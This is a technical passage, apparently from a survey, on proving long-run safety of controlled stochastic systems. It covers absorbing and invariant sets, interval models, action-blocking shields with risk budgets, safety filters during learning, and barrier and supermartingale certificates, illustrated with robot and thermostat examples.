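The hardest step is from statement 1 to statement 2. Let Aₙ be the set of states from which the system survives n steps with probability 1. These sets shrink as n grows, and the two assumptions make each of them compact. If none of them were empty, their intersection would be nonempty and would form an absorbing set. So if there is no absorbing subset, Aₘ is empty for some m. By compactness, there is then a ρ < 1 such that the probability of surviving m steps is at most ρ from every state. Each further m steps multiply the survival probability by at most ρ, and S shrinks distances in the same way.

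Applying S repeatedly can therefore give a contraction only if the probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state. If the system has any chance of staying in a compact safe set forever, the equation for safety has several solutions. This limits the use of metric coinduction for undiscounted safety, because that rule needs a contraction. In the intact robot model, the operator B became eventually contractive only after Dock's value was fixed at 0, which removed the absorbing set from the calculation.

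Choosing a better policy does not help either. Tkachev and colleagues prove that if every policy, from every state, has at most some fixed probability below 1 of staying safe for m steps, then the best achievable probability of staying safe forever is 0. In a heated-room example from Lavaei and colleagues, the random temperature changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C per step. If the temperature has to stay between 19 and 23 °C, even a thermostat that could always aim for exactly 21 °C would miss the range with a probability of about 0.00086 per step. Therefore, no thermostat can have more than about a 42% chance of keeping the temperature in range for 1,000 steps, and none has any chance of doing so forever.

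The compactness assumption is necessary. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a normally distributed random factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. The state 0 is absorbing, and a system that starts close to it has a positive probability of converging to it without leaving the interval. If we declare 0 unsafe, the safe set is no longer closed and has no absorbing subset. But a system that starts near 0 still has a positive probability of staying safe forever, because it can approach 0 without reaching it.

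### Bounded and Gaussian disturbances

Whether the line-following robot can stay safe forever depends on the tails of the disturbance w. If w is always between −0.1 and 0.1, the safe interval is invariant, because |x| ≤ 0.5 implies |0.8x + w| ≤ 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The robot then stays safe forever from every safe starting position.

With Gaussian disturbances, no bounded interval has this property, because a disturbance can be arbitrarily large. From any safe position, the expected next position is between −0.4 and 0.4. The chance of landing outside the safe interval is smallest when the expected position is 0, where it is roughly 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. The survival probability therefore shrinks by at least this proportion at every step, so the probability of staying safe forever is 0. The same argument works for any bounded safe set.

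These two models can be almost identical. Suppose an engineer truncates the Gaussian distribution at ±0.1, ten standard deviations from the mean. This changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most 1.5 × 10⁻²³, which is too little for any experiment to detect, but it raises the probability of staying safe forever from 0 to 1.

A guarantee can also have no margin for error when disturbances are bounded. If the true limit on w is 0.11 instead of 0.1, an invariant interval must reach at least 0.55 on each side, because 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.55, so none fits inside the safe interval. If every value of w up to this limit is possible, the robot eventually leaves the safe interval with probability 1.

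A designer can protect against this type of error by leaving a safety margin. If distances up to 0.6 were safe, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 would be invariant for any disturbance up to 0.12. Such a margin covers errors that move the next state by a limited distance, but not rare jumps of unlimited size like those in the counterexample.

### Reach an absorbing set, then stay

Tkachev and Abate also show how to calculate the probability of staying safe forever when it is not 0. The method first finds an absorbing subset of the safe set. Because the system stays safe with probability 1 once it enters this subset, the method then only needs to calculate the probability of reaching it without becoming unsafe on the way.

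In the intact robot model, the absorbing subset is Dock. Under the learned policy, the probability of reaching Dock from Home is 0.5 within one step, 0.725 within three, 0.826 within five and 0.906 within thirteen. Each of these numbers is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, which is about 0.909. Calculating more steps can only improve this bound, whereas the probability of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound that may fall to 0 as n grows. Grid methods are also usable again, because the journey to Dock has a finite horizon, which bounds the error λn.

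In a continuous system, the absorbing set may be a single point that the system approaches but never reaches. Tkachev and Abate surround it with a small region from which the risk of ever becoming unsafe is at most ε, and calculate the probability of reaching this region instead. This adds an error of at most ε. If the region covers a whole neighbourhood of the largest absorbing subset, the rest of the safe set has no absorbing subset. By the theorem, a run cannot stay there forever, so the error from stopping after n steps shrinks geometrically.

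They tried this on a nonlinear system with two coordinates. Its noise is Gaussian but proportional to the distance from the origin, so the origin is absorbing. The safe set is a square that extends 0.6 in each direction from the origin. The calculation had three sources of error:

| Source of error | At most |
|---|---|
| Stopping at a small square around the origin | 0.02 |
| Stopping after 50 steps | 0.112 |
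| Using a grid | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.232 |

The first bound comes from a supermartingale, the squared distance from the origin. The second holds because, at each step, a run outside the small square has at least about a 4.3% chance of entering it or leaving the safe set, so at most about 0.957⁵⁰ of the runs are undecided after 50 steps. The calculation took 24 hours on a desktop processor, and its result could still be wrong by almost a quarter. Tkachev and Abate note that more steps, a smaller region and a finer grid can make the error as small as needed, but each takes more computing.

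An absorbing subset does not guarantee a positive chance of safety from other states. In the example where a normally distributed factor multiplies x, the point 0 is absorbing for any standard deviation of the factor. If the standard deviation is below about 1.89, x tends to 0 and has a good chance of staying safe if it starts close enough to 0. Above that value, x eventually leaves any bounded interval with probability 1 from every starting point except 0.

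The main obstacle is finding the absorbing set. Tkachev and Abate say that no general automatic procedure is known for calculating absorbing sets exactly, and approximate calculations can only rule them out. A program can repeatedly discard the states whose probability of staying in the remaining set is clearly below 1. If no states are left, the safe set has no absorbing subset and safety forever is impossible. If some states are left, they may still not contain an absorbing set, because the program cannot distinguish a probability of 1 from one slightly below 1.

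### Certifying safety from samples of the disturbance

Wu and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the disturbance has a known, bounded range. They also assume that disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, which can be unknown. The assumptions described earlier, such as continuous dynamics and a compact safe set, still apply.

A robust invariant set is one that the system cannot leave under any disturbance in the range. Wu and colleagues' central theorem is that the safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set if and only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one state. Tkachev and Abate had already proved the corresponding result for absorbing sets. Wu and colleagues add that any closed absorbing subset is robustly invariant. Under their assumptions, if even one disturbance leads out of a closed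 set, the system has a positive probability of leaving it, which is impossible for an absorbing set.

A robust invariant set has the practical advantage of depending only on the dynamics and the range of the disturbance. A program can search for one without any probabilities, and checking it does not require distinguishing 1 from a number just below 1.

The method needs samples only for the steps before the system reaches the robust invariant set. It looks for a polynomial h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches the invariant set. Outside the invariant set, h is at most H, so a run that starts where h is at least β reaches the set within K steps, where K is about the logarithm of H/β to base γ. The run also stays safe during those steps because h stays positive.

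Requiring h to grow under every possible disturbance is often too strict. Wu and colleagues require it only for M sampled disturbances, and choose M so that, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance breaks the rule with probability at most ε. If h has m coefficients, their implementation needs

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

For ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and m = 15, this gives 1,528 samples. The number of samples, M, ranged from 1,194 to 2,394 across the nine benchmark systems, and a further experiment with ε = 0.15 used 306.

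The rule has to hold for up to K steps in a row, so the theorem guarantees safety forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. This is weaker than the 1 − ε in the problem statement, because ε in the theorem is the failure rate of a single step. With ε = 0.03, the guarantee is 97% for K = 1, 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15. If K stayed at 15, an overall guarantee of 97% would require an ε of about 0.002, and therefore about 22,600 samples.

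In one experiment, the safe set was a disc and the largest robust invariant set covered 10% of it. Requiring h to grow under every disturbance certified no states outside that invariant set. With samples, the method certified 87% of the disc, although the guarantee was weak at the states furthest from the invariant set. For one starting point, it proved a 94% probability of staying safe forever. For the same point, the bound from an earlier finite-horizon method fell with every step and was close to zero after 100 steps.

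Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with two to six coordinates. The robust invariant sets they found covered between 6.5% and 67% of the safe set. The regions from which a system was guaranteed at least an 80% chance of staying safe forever covered between 19% and 98%, and were larger than the invariant set in every case. Average computing time per system ranged from 23 seconds to about 16 minutes.

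These guarantees depend entirely on the assumed range of the disturbance being correct. In one of the nine systems, the disturbances have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, cut off at ±0.78, which is 26 standard deviations from the mean. The system's robust invariant set covers about half of the safe set. Removing the cutoff would change the distribution by less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but the system would then have no absorbing subset, and the probability of staying safe forever would be 0 from every state. Samples cannot confirm such a cutoff, since they would almost certainly look the same without it.

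### Interval models

A guarantee can survive modelling errors that stay within known limits. An interval model gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single number, and we can calculate the lowest and highest risk that these limits allow. If the true probabilities lie within the limits at every step, the true risk lies between these two values for any horizon.

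Suppose an engineer knows only that the robot at Edge slips with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 when it picks "back". If the slip probability is s, the risk of ever crashing from Home is s/(1 + s), so it lies between 4.8% and 13.0%. This bound is useful over unlimited time even though the slip probability may be wrong by half its value. If the engineer also allows for a crash at Dock with a probability between 0 and one in a million, the upper limit on the risk from Home rises to 100%.

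The one-step check on upper bounds explains the difference. The earlier certificate used guessed risks of 0.1 at Home and 0.2 at Edge. Applying B once gave 0.19 at Edge, which left slack of 0.01, so the certificate remains valid for any slip probability up to 1/9, or about 11%. Dock has no slack because the guess there equals its own average.

No certificate has slack at every state of a finite absorbing set. At the state where the guess u is smallest, all successors are also in the set, so the average of u over them is at least as large as u at that state, and the check can hold only with equality. If u is below 1 there, adding any chance of a crash from that state breaks the certificate. A proof that the risk is below 1 therefore tolerates errors in the probabilities on the way to an absorbing set, but not an omitted route from that set to an unsafe state.

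Interval models can also replace the grid's single error λ. For each pair of cells, the engineer calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of moving from a point in the first cell to the second. If the line-following robot's disturbances never exceed 0.1, no point in any cell of the safe interval can lead outside it, so both limits on the probability of leaving are exactly 0. The interval model proves that the robot is safe forever, while the general bound λn becomes useless after 62 steps. With Gaussian disturbances, the upper limit on the probability of leaving is above 0 in every cell, and the model correctly gives a risk of 1 over unlimited time.

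Lavaei and colleagues include bounds of this type among the guarantees a finite model can provide. They suggest future research on building interval models of large systems from models of their parts.

### Whether a long finite horizon is the better target

If disturbances are unbounded, safety forever may be the wrong goal. No machine runs forever, and Wu and colleagues accept that finite-time safety is often enough for tasks that end, such as a single mission. For the line-following robot with Gaussian disturbances, the infinite-horizon risk is 1 for every controller, whereas the finite-horizon risk distinguishes a good controller from a bad one.

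If the disturbance has standard deviation σ and the robot starts on the line, the standard deviation of its distance from the line never exceeds σ/0.6. The n-step risk is therefore at most n times the probability that a normal variable with this standard deviation falls outside ±0.5. At ten steps a second, ten years of continuous driving take about 3.2 billion steps.

| σ, in metres | Risk over a million steps, at most | Risk over ten years, at most | Risk over unlimited time |
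|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸⁷ | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.00000006 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | no useful bound | 1 |

The finite-horizon figures are also less sensitive to details that nobody can check. For σ = 0.01, cutting off the Gaussian disturbance at ±0.1 changes the million-step risk by at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but it changes the infinite-horizon risk from 1 to 0. The Gaussian is an idealisation, since a real floor cannot push a robot arbitrarily far, and measurements contain almost no information about events ten standard deviations from the mean.

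This reply is strongest when the engineer has a good reason for choosing a particular horizon and can calculate the risk up to it. A short formula was enough for the table because the system is linear and has one coordinate. For a neural network policy in a complicated environment, a million-step calculation may be infeasible, whereas an invariant set needs only a one-step check if the disturbances are bounded. The horizon also has to cover the total exposure. With σ = 0.04, the bound for one robot over ten years is 0.0002, but for a fleet of 10,000 robots the same method gives no useful bound on the chance that at least one becomes unsafe.

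## Shields that check each action

A shield is a filter that blocks or replaces a policy's action when the action fails a safety check. The safety proof is about the filter, so it holds for every policy behind it, whereas a proof about one learned policy has to be redone whenever training changes that policy. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in a preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and then at a 2018 conference. They state the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, and a program computes the shield from that rule and a model of the environment. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as runtime enforcement because it checks actions while the system runs.

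### The filter and its proof

The construction starts from W, the largest set of states from which some choice of actions guarantees that the system stays safe. W is the greatest fixed point of the operator G, and for the robot it is {Home, Edge, Dock}. The shield allows an action only if every possible successor lies in W.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | work | Edge, Dock | allows |
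| Edge | back | Home, Slope | blocks |
| Edge | park | Dock | allows |
| Dock | no choice | Dock | allows |

When the learned policy proposes "back" at Edge, the shield carries out "park" instead. If several actions are allowed, the shield can pick the replacement at random or by a fixed order of preference, as Goodall and colleagues describe.

Since W = G(W), every state in W has at least one allowed action, meaning one whose successors all lie in W. The shield lets through only allowed actions, so a robot that starts in W never leaves it, by the same induction on time as for an invariant set. Since W contains no unsafe state, the robot stays safe forever.

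This proof holds for any policy, including one that is untrained, random, dependent on the past or designed to cause a crash. The robot is therefore safe from the first training episode, when the policy's actions are still mostly random.

The shield also blocks only actions that no surely safe policy would take, because each blocked action can lead outside W, where no later choice of actions can guarantee safety. The robot gets less work done with the shield. Under the learned policy it visits Home 1.8 times on average before it docks or crashes, but with the shield it visits only once. In tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, however, agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without one and usually learned better.

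### Filters with a single backup controller

Aerospace engineers use a related design, runtime assurance, in which a trusted backup controller takes over from an untrusted one when necessary. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the common practice of switching only when a lookahead finds an unsafe state. The backup may then take over too late, which is also why a lookahead fails near the slope. The researchers easily found such failures in simulated vehicles.

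The remedy is to switch to the backup controller before the system leaves a recoverable set. This set contains no unsafe states, and the system never leaves it under the backup controller. The proof is the same as for a shield, with the backup controller's action as the one that is always available.

A recoverable set can be much smaller than W because it relies on one backup. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the system starts in state A, where the backup stays in A and the untrusted controller moves to B. From B, the untrusted controller returns to A, but the backup crashes. The only nonempty recoverable set is {A}, so the filter never lets the untrusted controller act, although moving between A and B forever is safe. A shield computed over both controllers has W = {A, B} and allows that movement.

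Miller and colleagues prefer to train the switch, with a penalty for entering an unsafe state. For a deterministic model with n states and rewards between 0 and r, they prove that a penalty of r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) makes every optimal memoryless policy safe, provided that a safe policy exists. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 105r for 5 states and 2.3 million r for 1,000 states. Their trained switches stayed safe in the tests and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the lookahead designs did. But unlike a shield's guarantee, theirs depends on how well training went, because the theorem covers only exactly optimal policies and training a neural network doesn't ensure finding one.

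### Why a risk limit on each action fails

When sure safety is impossible or too restrictive, a designer may accept some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended shields to this case. A simple way to build such a shield is to limit the risk of each action.

Let β\*(s) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s. The function β\* is the least fixed point of Bmin. If all later actions are chosen to minimize risk, an action's risk is the expected value of β\* at the next state. For the robot, β\* is 0 at Home, Edge and Dock, and 1 at Slope and Crash. "Park" has risk 0 and "back" has risk 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 allows both.

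But the shield allows "back" every time. The figure of 0.1 holds only if the robot parks on its next visit to Edge, which the shield does not enforce. The learned policy passes every check, yet its total risk from Edge is 2/11, or about 18%. If "work" always led to Edge instead of sometimes to Dock, the same policy would still pass every check and would crash with probability one.

Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. If the robot can repeat an action forever, the total risk can still reach one even when each attempt has a risk of one in a million, as at the leaky Dock. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that Jansen and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the resulting policy, which may violate the safety requirement in practice.

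### Risk budgets

One repair is to fix shrinking limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … with a finite sum. At step t, the shield allows actions with risk at most εₜ, and otherwise takes the safest action. No step then raises the expected value of β\* by more than εₜ, so the total risk is at most the initial value of β\* plus the sum of the limits. *RECREG* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind for a shield that falls back on a known safe policy.

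The term for the start is needed because the total risk can exceed the sum of the limits. Suppose the first move carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1 and the limits also sum to 0.1. A robot that survives the first move can still take the further risk that later limits allow, which brings the total risk above 0.1.

A fixed schedule also leaves some of the allowed risk unused. With limits of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, the robot may never choose "back", although choosing it once would fit within a total risk limit of 0.1.

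A better repair is to include the remaining budget in the state. In the version that Goodall and colleagues describe, the shield allows an action only if its risk is at most the current budget. The shield then subtracts this risk from the budget and adds β\* of the state the robot reaches. The following example shows this for a robot that starts at Edge with a budget of 0.1.

| State | Budget | Allowed actions | Budget afterwards |
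|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, first visit | 0.1 | back, park | after "back": 0 at Home, 1 at Slope |
| Home | 0 | work | 0 |
| Edge, second visit | 0 | park | 0 |

After one "back" the budget is used up and only "park" is left, so the total risk is 0.1. The budget at Slope is 1 because the crash is now certain.

This rule is stricter than necessary from Home. With a budget of 0.1, the robot goes to Dock half the time and takes the whole budget there, where the budget has no use. The other half of the time, it can choose "back" once, so the total risk is only 0.05.

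### Letting the learner divide the budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this waste by letting the learner decide how much risk to allow in each possible next state. They assume a finite MDP in which the transition probabilities that matter for safety are known, though the rewards can be unknown. The goal is to maximize discounted reward while keeping the undiscounted risk over unlimited time at or below a chosen limit p.

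Their construction has three parts:

1. Compute an upper bound β on the lowest achievable risk β\*, with Bmin(β) ≤ β and β at most p at the start.
2. Add a number q to each state, the risk still permitted from there. It starts at p and may never be below β, so at an unsafe state it is 1.
3. With each action, have the learner name a new q for every possible successor. The average of these numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities, must be at most the current q.

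From Home with q = 0.1, the learner can assign 0.2 to Edge and 0 to Dock. At Edge, choosing "back" uses 0.1 × 1 of the 0.2 for Slope, which leaves up to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, for Home. That is more than the robot had at the start, so it can choose "back" on every visit. Allowing this is correct because the learned policy's total risk from Home is 1/11, which is below 0.1. The values 0.1 at Home, 0.2 at Edge and 0 at Dock are the guess that passed the earlier one-step check.

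If p is 0.09, slightly below 1/11, the permitted risk shrinks with each round instead. The shield allows "back" five times and blocks it the sixth time. Five is the most that p allows, since the total risk from Home is 0.0892 with five and would be 0.0902 with six. The learner may also randomise, for example by choosing "back" with a probability of about 0.83 on the next visit after the fifth "back".

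The induction rule proves that the total stays bounded, with the budget q serving as the certificate. The proof uses q as the guess u at the risk from each enlarged state. Since q is 1 at unsafe states, and everywhere else its average after one step is at most its current value, the guess passes the check B(u) ≤ u. The risk from any enlarged state is therefore at most its q. Since q starts at p, the risk from the start is at most p for every policy the learner might try.

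The learner always has an allowed move, because it can take the safest action and assign β to the successors. The average of these values is at most β at the current state, and hence at most q. This step needs β to be a checked upper bound, but ordinary value iteration from zero would give a lower bound. If the program stopped while its value for Slope was still 0, the learner could assign Slope a permitted risk of 0, and the robot would have no allowed action there.

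A policy that uses q also keeps track of the remaining risk, which it needs because the best policy may depend on the past when rewards are discounted and risk is not. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that with the exact β\*, the best policy behind the shield is the best of all policies with risk at most p. With an approximate β, the loss in reward tends to zero as β approaches β\*, if some policy has risk strictly below p.

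Tests of the shield used six simulated environments with between 81 and about 100,000 states, and permitted risks from 0.1% to 5%. In one environment, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava on a 20-by-20 grid, and each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.04. In another, a Pacman player collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The Pacman shield was computed from a model without coins, since coins do not affect safety.

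The agents learned with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. With the shield, they stayed within the permitted risk throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the bridge and bomb-avoidance grids. They usually learned slightly more slowly than agents without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridges, where the direct route is too dangerous. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods for constrained learning, seemed to learn the safety limit but earned much less reward.

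"Safe during training" here refers to the risk per episode. The Pacman agent trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so it went through at least 500 episodes. A permitted risk of 1% per episode allows five expected collisions over 500 episodes. The episodes were finite, so the claim about unlimited time rests on the proof.

### Separating the task from safety

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026) that a perfect safety filter does not worsen a policy's performance in the long run. Engineers often worry that filters will spoil learning, because a policy that does not know about the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides and end up behaving poorly. The paper's filters work like set-based shields but apply directly to systems with continuous states.

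A perfect filter keeps the system in the largest safe set W and changes an action only if the action could lead outside it. The theorem also assumes that

- W is nonempty and closed, and every training episode starts in it,
- the transition probabilities, rewards and filter do not change over time,
- rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.

The learner treats the filter as part of the environment. It proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the learner receives the reward for the action actually carried out. This filtered environment is an ordinary discounted MDP, so algorithms that converge on all such MDPs also converge on this one.

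The best reward achievable with the filter equals the best reward of any surely safe policy. Any policy run through the filter produces a surely safe sequence of actions and earns the reward for those actions, so it cannot exceed the best surely safe reward. A surely safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward with or without it. If training comes within ε of the best reward achievable with the filter, the filtered policy is therefore within ε of the best surely safe reward.

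In the robot example, "back" and "park" have the same effect at Edge when the filter is on. Training therefore does not favor either, and the learner may keep proposing "back" forever. This is harmless while the filter stays on, but removing it after training would restore the risk.

The filter must also be present during training, because the theorem does not cover a policy trained without a filter and restricted only at deployment. Such a policy may have learned a route that depends on being able to go "back" later. Miller and colleagues make the same point about adding a shield after training.

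The comparison is with the best surely safe policy, so the agent still loses any reward that only riskier policies can earn. A filter that uses a smaller invariant set than W can make it lose more. The theorem also does not cover how fast the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop within a fixed time. Because a stopped car can stay stopped, a finite simulation can show safety over unlimited time if it covers every disturbance. At Edge, for example, a single random simulation of "back" would end at Home 90% of the time and not reveal the danger.

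Training with the simulation filter produced no violations in five runs on each task. The neural filter had some, though fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm without a filter. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the alternatives. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments support the practical method more than they test the theorem.

### Actions certified in advance

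A designer can avoid checking actions at run time by giving the learner only actions that keep the system within a fixed set of safe states, whichever state in the set it is in. Every sequence of these actions is then safe, by the same induction as before. For the robot near the slope, the designer would remove the action "back".

The line-following robot gives a learner more choice. With disturbances of at most 0.1, the earlier controller, which removes a fifth of the sideways distance at each step, keeps the robot within 0.5 metres of the line. Controllers that remove half or all of the distance also keep it within that range. Because all three share this invariant interval, the learner can safely switch among them at every step, in any order.

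Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, apply this idea to a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. Each action selects a set of feedback gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors. They compared the trained policy with three others that chose gains partly or wholly at random. Each policy made 40 ten-second flights, and no flight became unsafe. The trained policy performed best and switched gains an average of 27 times per flight, compared with 987 for the fully random one.

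Their proof has a gap, however, because it shows only that each choice of gains has its own invariant set. Safety under switching requires one set that is invariant under every choice. Suppose the first controller keeps x² + 4y² from growing and the second does the same for 4x² + y². From the point (2, 0), the second controller's guarantee allows the system to reach (0, 4). From there, the first controller's guarantee allows it to reach (8, 0). Repeated switching can therefore take the system arbitrarily far without violating either guarantee.

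Tsai and colleagues require each choice to stay in place for a minimum time. This can prevent the problem if the minimum is long enough, but they do not prove that theirs is. The random test switched 987 times in 1,000 time steps, so its minimum must have been very short. Forty flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that one policy fails in at most about 7.5% of ten-second flights, so the tests cannot replace a proof of safety. A single function that no choice of gains can increase on the edge of the safe set would provide one.

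### What a shield has to know

The 2017 preprint calls the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe the main downside of shielding, but says building one is worth the effort. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call known safety dynamics a strong assumption that most shielding methods make. The leaky dock shows how much a shield depends on its model. A shield built from the intact model sends the robot to Dock, where it eventually crashes with probability one. With the leaky model, W is empty and β\* is 1 everywhere, so the shield cannot start, even with a generous budget.

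*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a budget with worst-case analysis by considering the highest probability of failure that any adversary can cause. If an adversary could set the robot's chance of slipping anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the shield would have to count "back" as a risk of 0.15, and a budget of 0.1 would no longer allow it. *ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model, but its budget conditions hold only approximately and limit expected discounted cost. That cost can be tiny even when a crash is certain, as at the leaky Dock.

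Even with a correct model, a shield may have few actions it can allow. If "park" were unavailable at Edge, W would contain only Dock, and a robot at Home would be outside it from the start. With Gaussian disturbances, W is empty for any bounded safe region. W is also hard to compute. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the standard grid-based method at six continuous dimensions, while the car in their tests has more than 40 observed quantities. Designers of larger systems therefore have to use a smaller set, which blocks more actions than necessary, or an approximation, which can let unsafe actions through.

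The shield also has to identify the current state. Suppose the robot's sensors cannot distinguish Edge from a ledge where "park" leads to a crash and "back" leads safely Home. Each place has a safe action, but no action is safe at both. Unless the robot's earlier movements reveal where it is, the shield has to keep it away from both places.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* introduces shields for partially observed models. Computing a policy that never enters unsafe states and reaches a goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete for these models, so the time required can grow exponentially with their size. But methods based on logical constraint solvers scale well in experiments.

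Late readings cause the same difficulty. If the last reading showed Home and is one step old, the robot may now be at Edge or Dock, so the shield has to find an action that is safe at both. Here "park" works, since the robot has no choice at Dock. With longer delays, the set of possible states usually grows, and fewer actions are safe in all of them.

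## Barrier functions and supermartingales

A shield needs a set of safe states that the system can always stay inside. When the state space is continuous, this set can be hard to write down. A barrier function describes it indirectly by assigning a number V to each state, so that the set consists of all states where V is at most some threshold. The counterpart for random systems is a supermartingale, which gives an upper bound on the risk of reaching an unsafe state.

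### One function in place of a set

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give the conditions for a system whose disturbances have a known range but no probabilities. A function V on states is a barrier function if there are numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

1. V is at most γ at every starting state,
2. V is at least η at every unsafe state,
3. from any state where V is at most δ, V is also at most δ at every possible next state.

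The region where V ≤ δ is then an invariant set. It contains every starting state because γ ≤ δ, it contains no unsafe state because δ < η, and condition 3 is the closure condition. If the policy is not yet fixed, condition 3 only requires that some action keep V at or below δ, and a shield can allow exactly the actions that do.

The first line-following robot halves its distance x from the line at each step, then moves by up to 1 cm in either direction. A distance of 3 cm or more is unsafe. If the robot starts on the line, V = |x| is a barrier function with γ = 0, δ = 2 and η = 3. Some stricter definitions require that V never increase from any state. The function |x| doesn't satisfy them, because a robot on the line can move 1 cm away from it. If V is instead the larger of |x| and 2, it is constant inside the invariant interval and satisfies the stricter definitions.

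*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a function replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition at each state. For continuous-time systems, checking the boundary of the region is often enough, because a trajectory cannot leave without crossing it. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary, so condition 3 has to hold throughout the region.

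### Looking K steps ahead

A natural choice of V can fail condition 3 even when the system is safe. Suppose each step sends a state (x, y) to (2y, x/4), and let V be the larger of |x| and |y|. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 0.5, and it is unsafe when V is 1.5 or more. The region where V ≤ 1 is not invariant, because (0, 1) leads to (2, 0). But over two steps (x, y) becomes (x/2, y/2), so V halves.

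The K-step version of the conditions uses this. Condition 1 must hold for the first K states of every run. Condition 3 now requires that if V is at most δ at K states in a row, it is also at most δ at the next state. By induction, V then stays at or below δ forever. In the example, K = 2 and γ = δ = 1 satisfy the conditions.

This is k-induction again, and it also relies on an ordinary invariant set. For a fixed policy, the set contains the states from which V is at most δ now and for the next K − 1 steps. In the example, these are the states with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 0.5. A one-step proof needs a better function, such as the larger of |x| and 2|y|.

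The K-step version therefore lets an engineer use a simpler V, but does not make any more systems provably safe. According to Alavi and colleagues, for every K, including 1, a system is safe if and only if it has a K-step barrier function. However, condition 3 now involves K steps of the dynamics, so if the policy is a neural network, a verifier has to analyze K applications of the network.

### A bound on risk from a supermartingale

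In a random system, V may rise on some runs as long as it does not rise on average. Let V be a function on states that is never negative and is at least λ > 0 at every unsafe state. Suppose that from every state where V is below λ, the expected value of V at the next step is at most its current value. Then

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(start)/λ.

Ville's inequality, which some authors credit to Joseph Doob, bounds the probability that V ever reaches λ by V(start)/λ. The proof stops each run when V first reaches λ and holds V fixed from then on. The expected value of V in the stopped process never rises, so after n steps it is at most V(start). Runs that have reached λ by then contribute at least λ each, and the others contribute at least 0. Hence the probability of reaching λ within n steps is at most V(start)/λ. This bound does not depend on n, so it also holds over unlimited time.

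The same function V gives a certificate for the induction rule for risk. Let u = min(V/λ, 1). Then u is 1 at unsafe states, and everywhere else its expected value after one step is at most its current value, so u passes the one-step check for an upper bound on the risk. The guesses of 0.1 at Home and 0.2 at Edge were the values of a supermartingale with λ = 1.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) uses the form with λ = 1. If V is at most γ at every starting state, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − γ.

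For example, suppose x starts at 0.1 and each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. States with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The average factor is 0.95, so V = |x| is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1/1 = 10%.

Taking V(x) = |x|^1.46 gives a better bound. Its average factor is about 0.999, which is still below 1, so the risk is at most 0.1^1.46, or about 3.5%. The true risk is about 2.9%. Taking V(x) = x² would give a false bound of 1%, because its average factor is 1.105 and it is therefore not a supermartingale.

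The proof works because the noise in this system shrinks with x and vanishes at 0, which makes 0 an absorbing state. If a disturbance of 0.0001 in a random direction followed each multiplication, the state could never settle at 0 and the safe region would no longer contain an absorbing set. The system would then eventually fail with probability one.

### When the expected value may rise

With the extra disturbance, the average of |x| after one step can be as much as 0.95|x| + 0.0001, which exceeds |x| when x is close to 0. V = |x| can still prove a bound over a fixed number of steps.

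Suppose V may rise by at most c per step in expectation. Over a horizon of N steps, add to V an allowance of c for each remaining step. The sum starts at V(start) + cN. At each step the allowance falls by c, which offsets the largest possible expected rise in V, so the sum is a supermartingale. The stopping argument then gives

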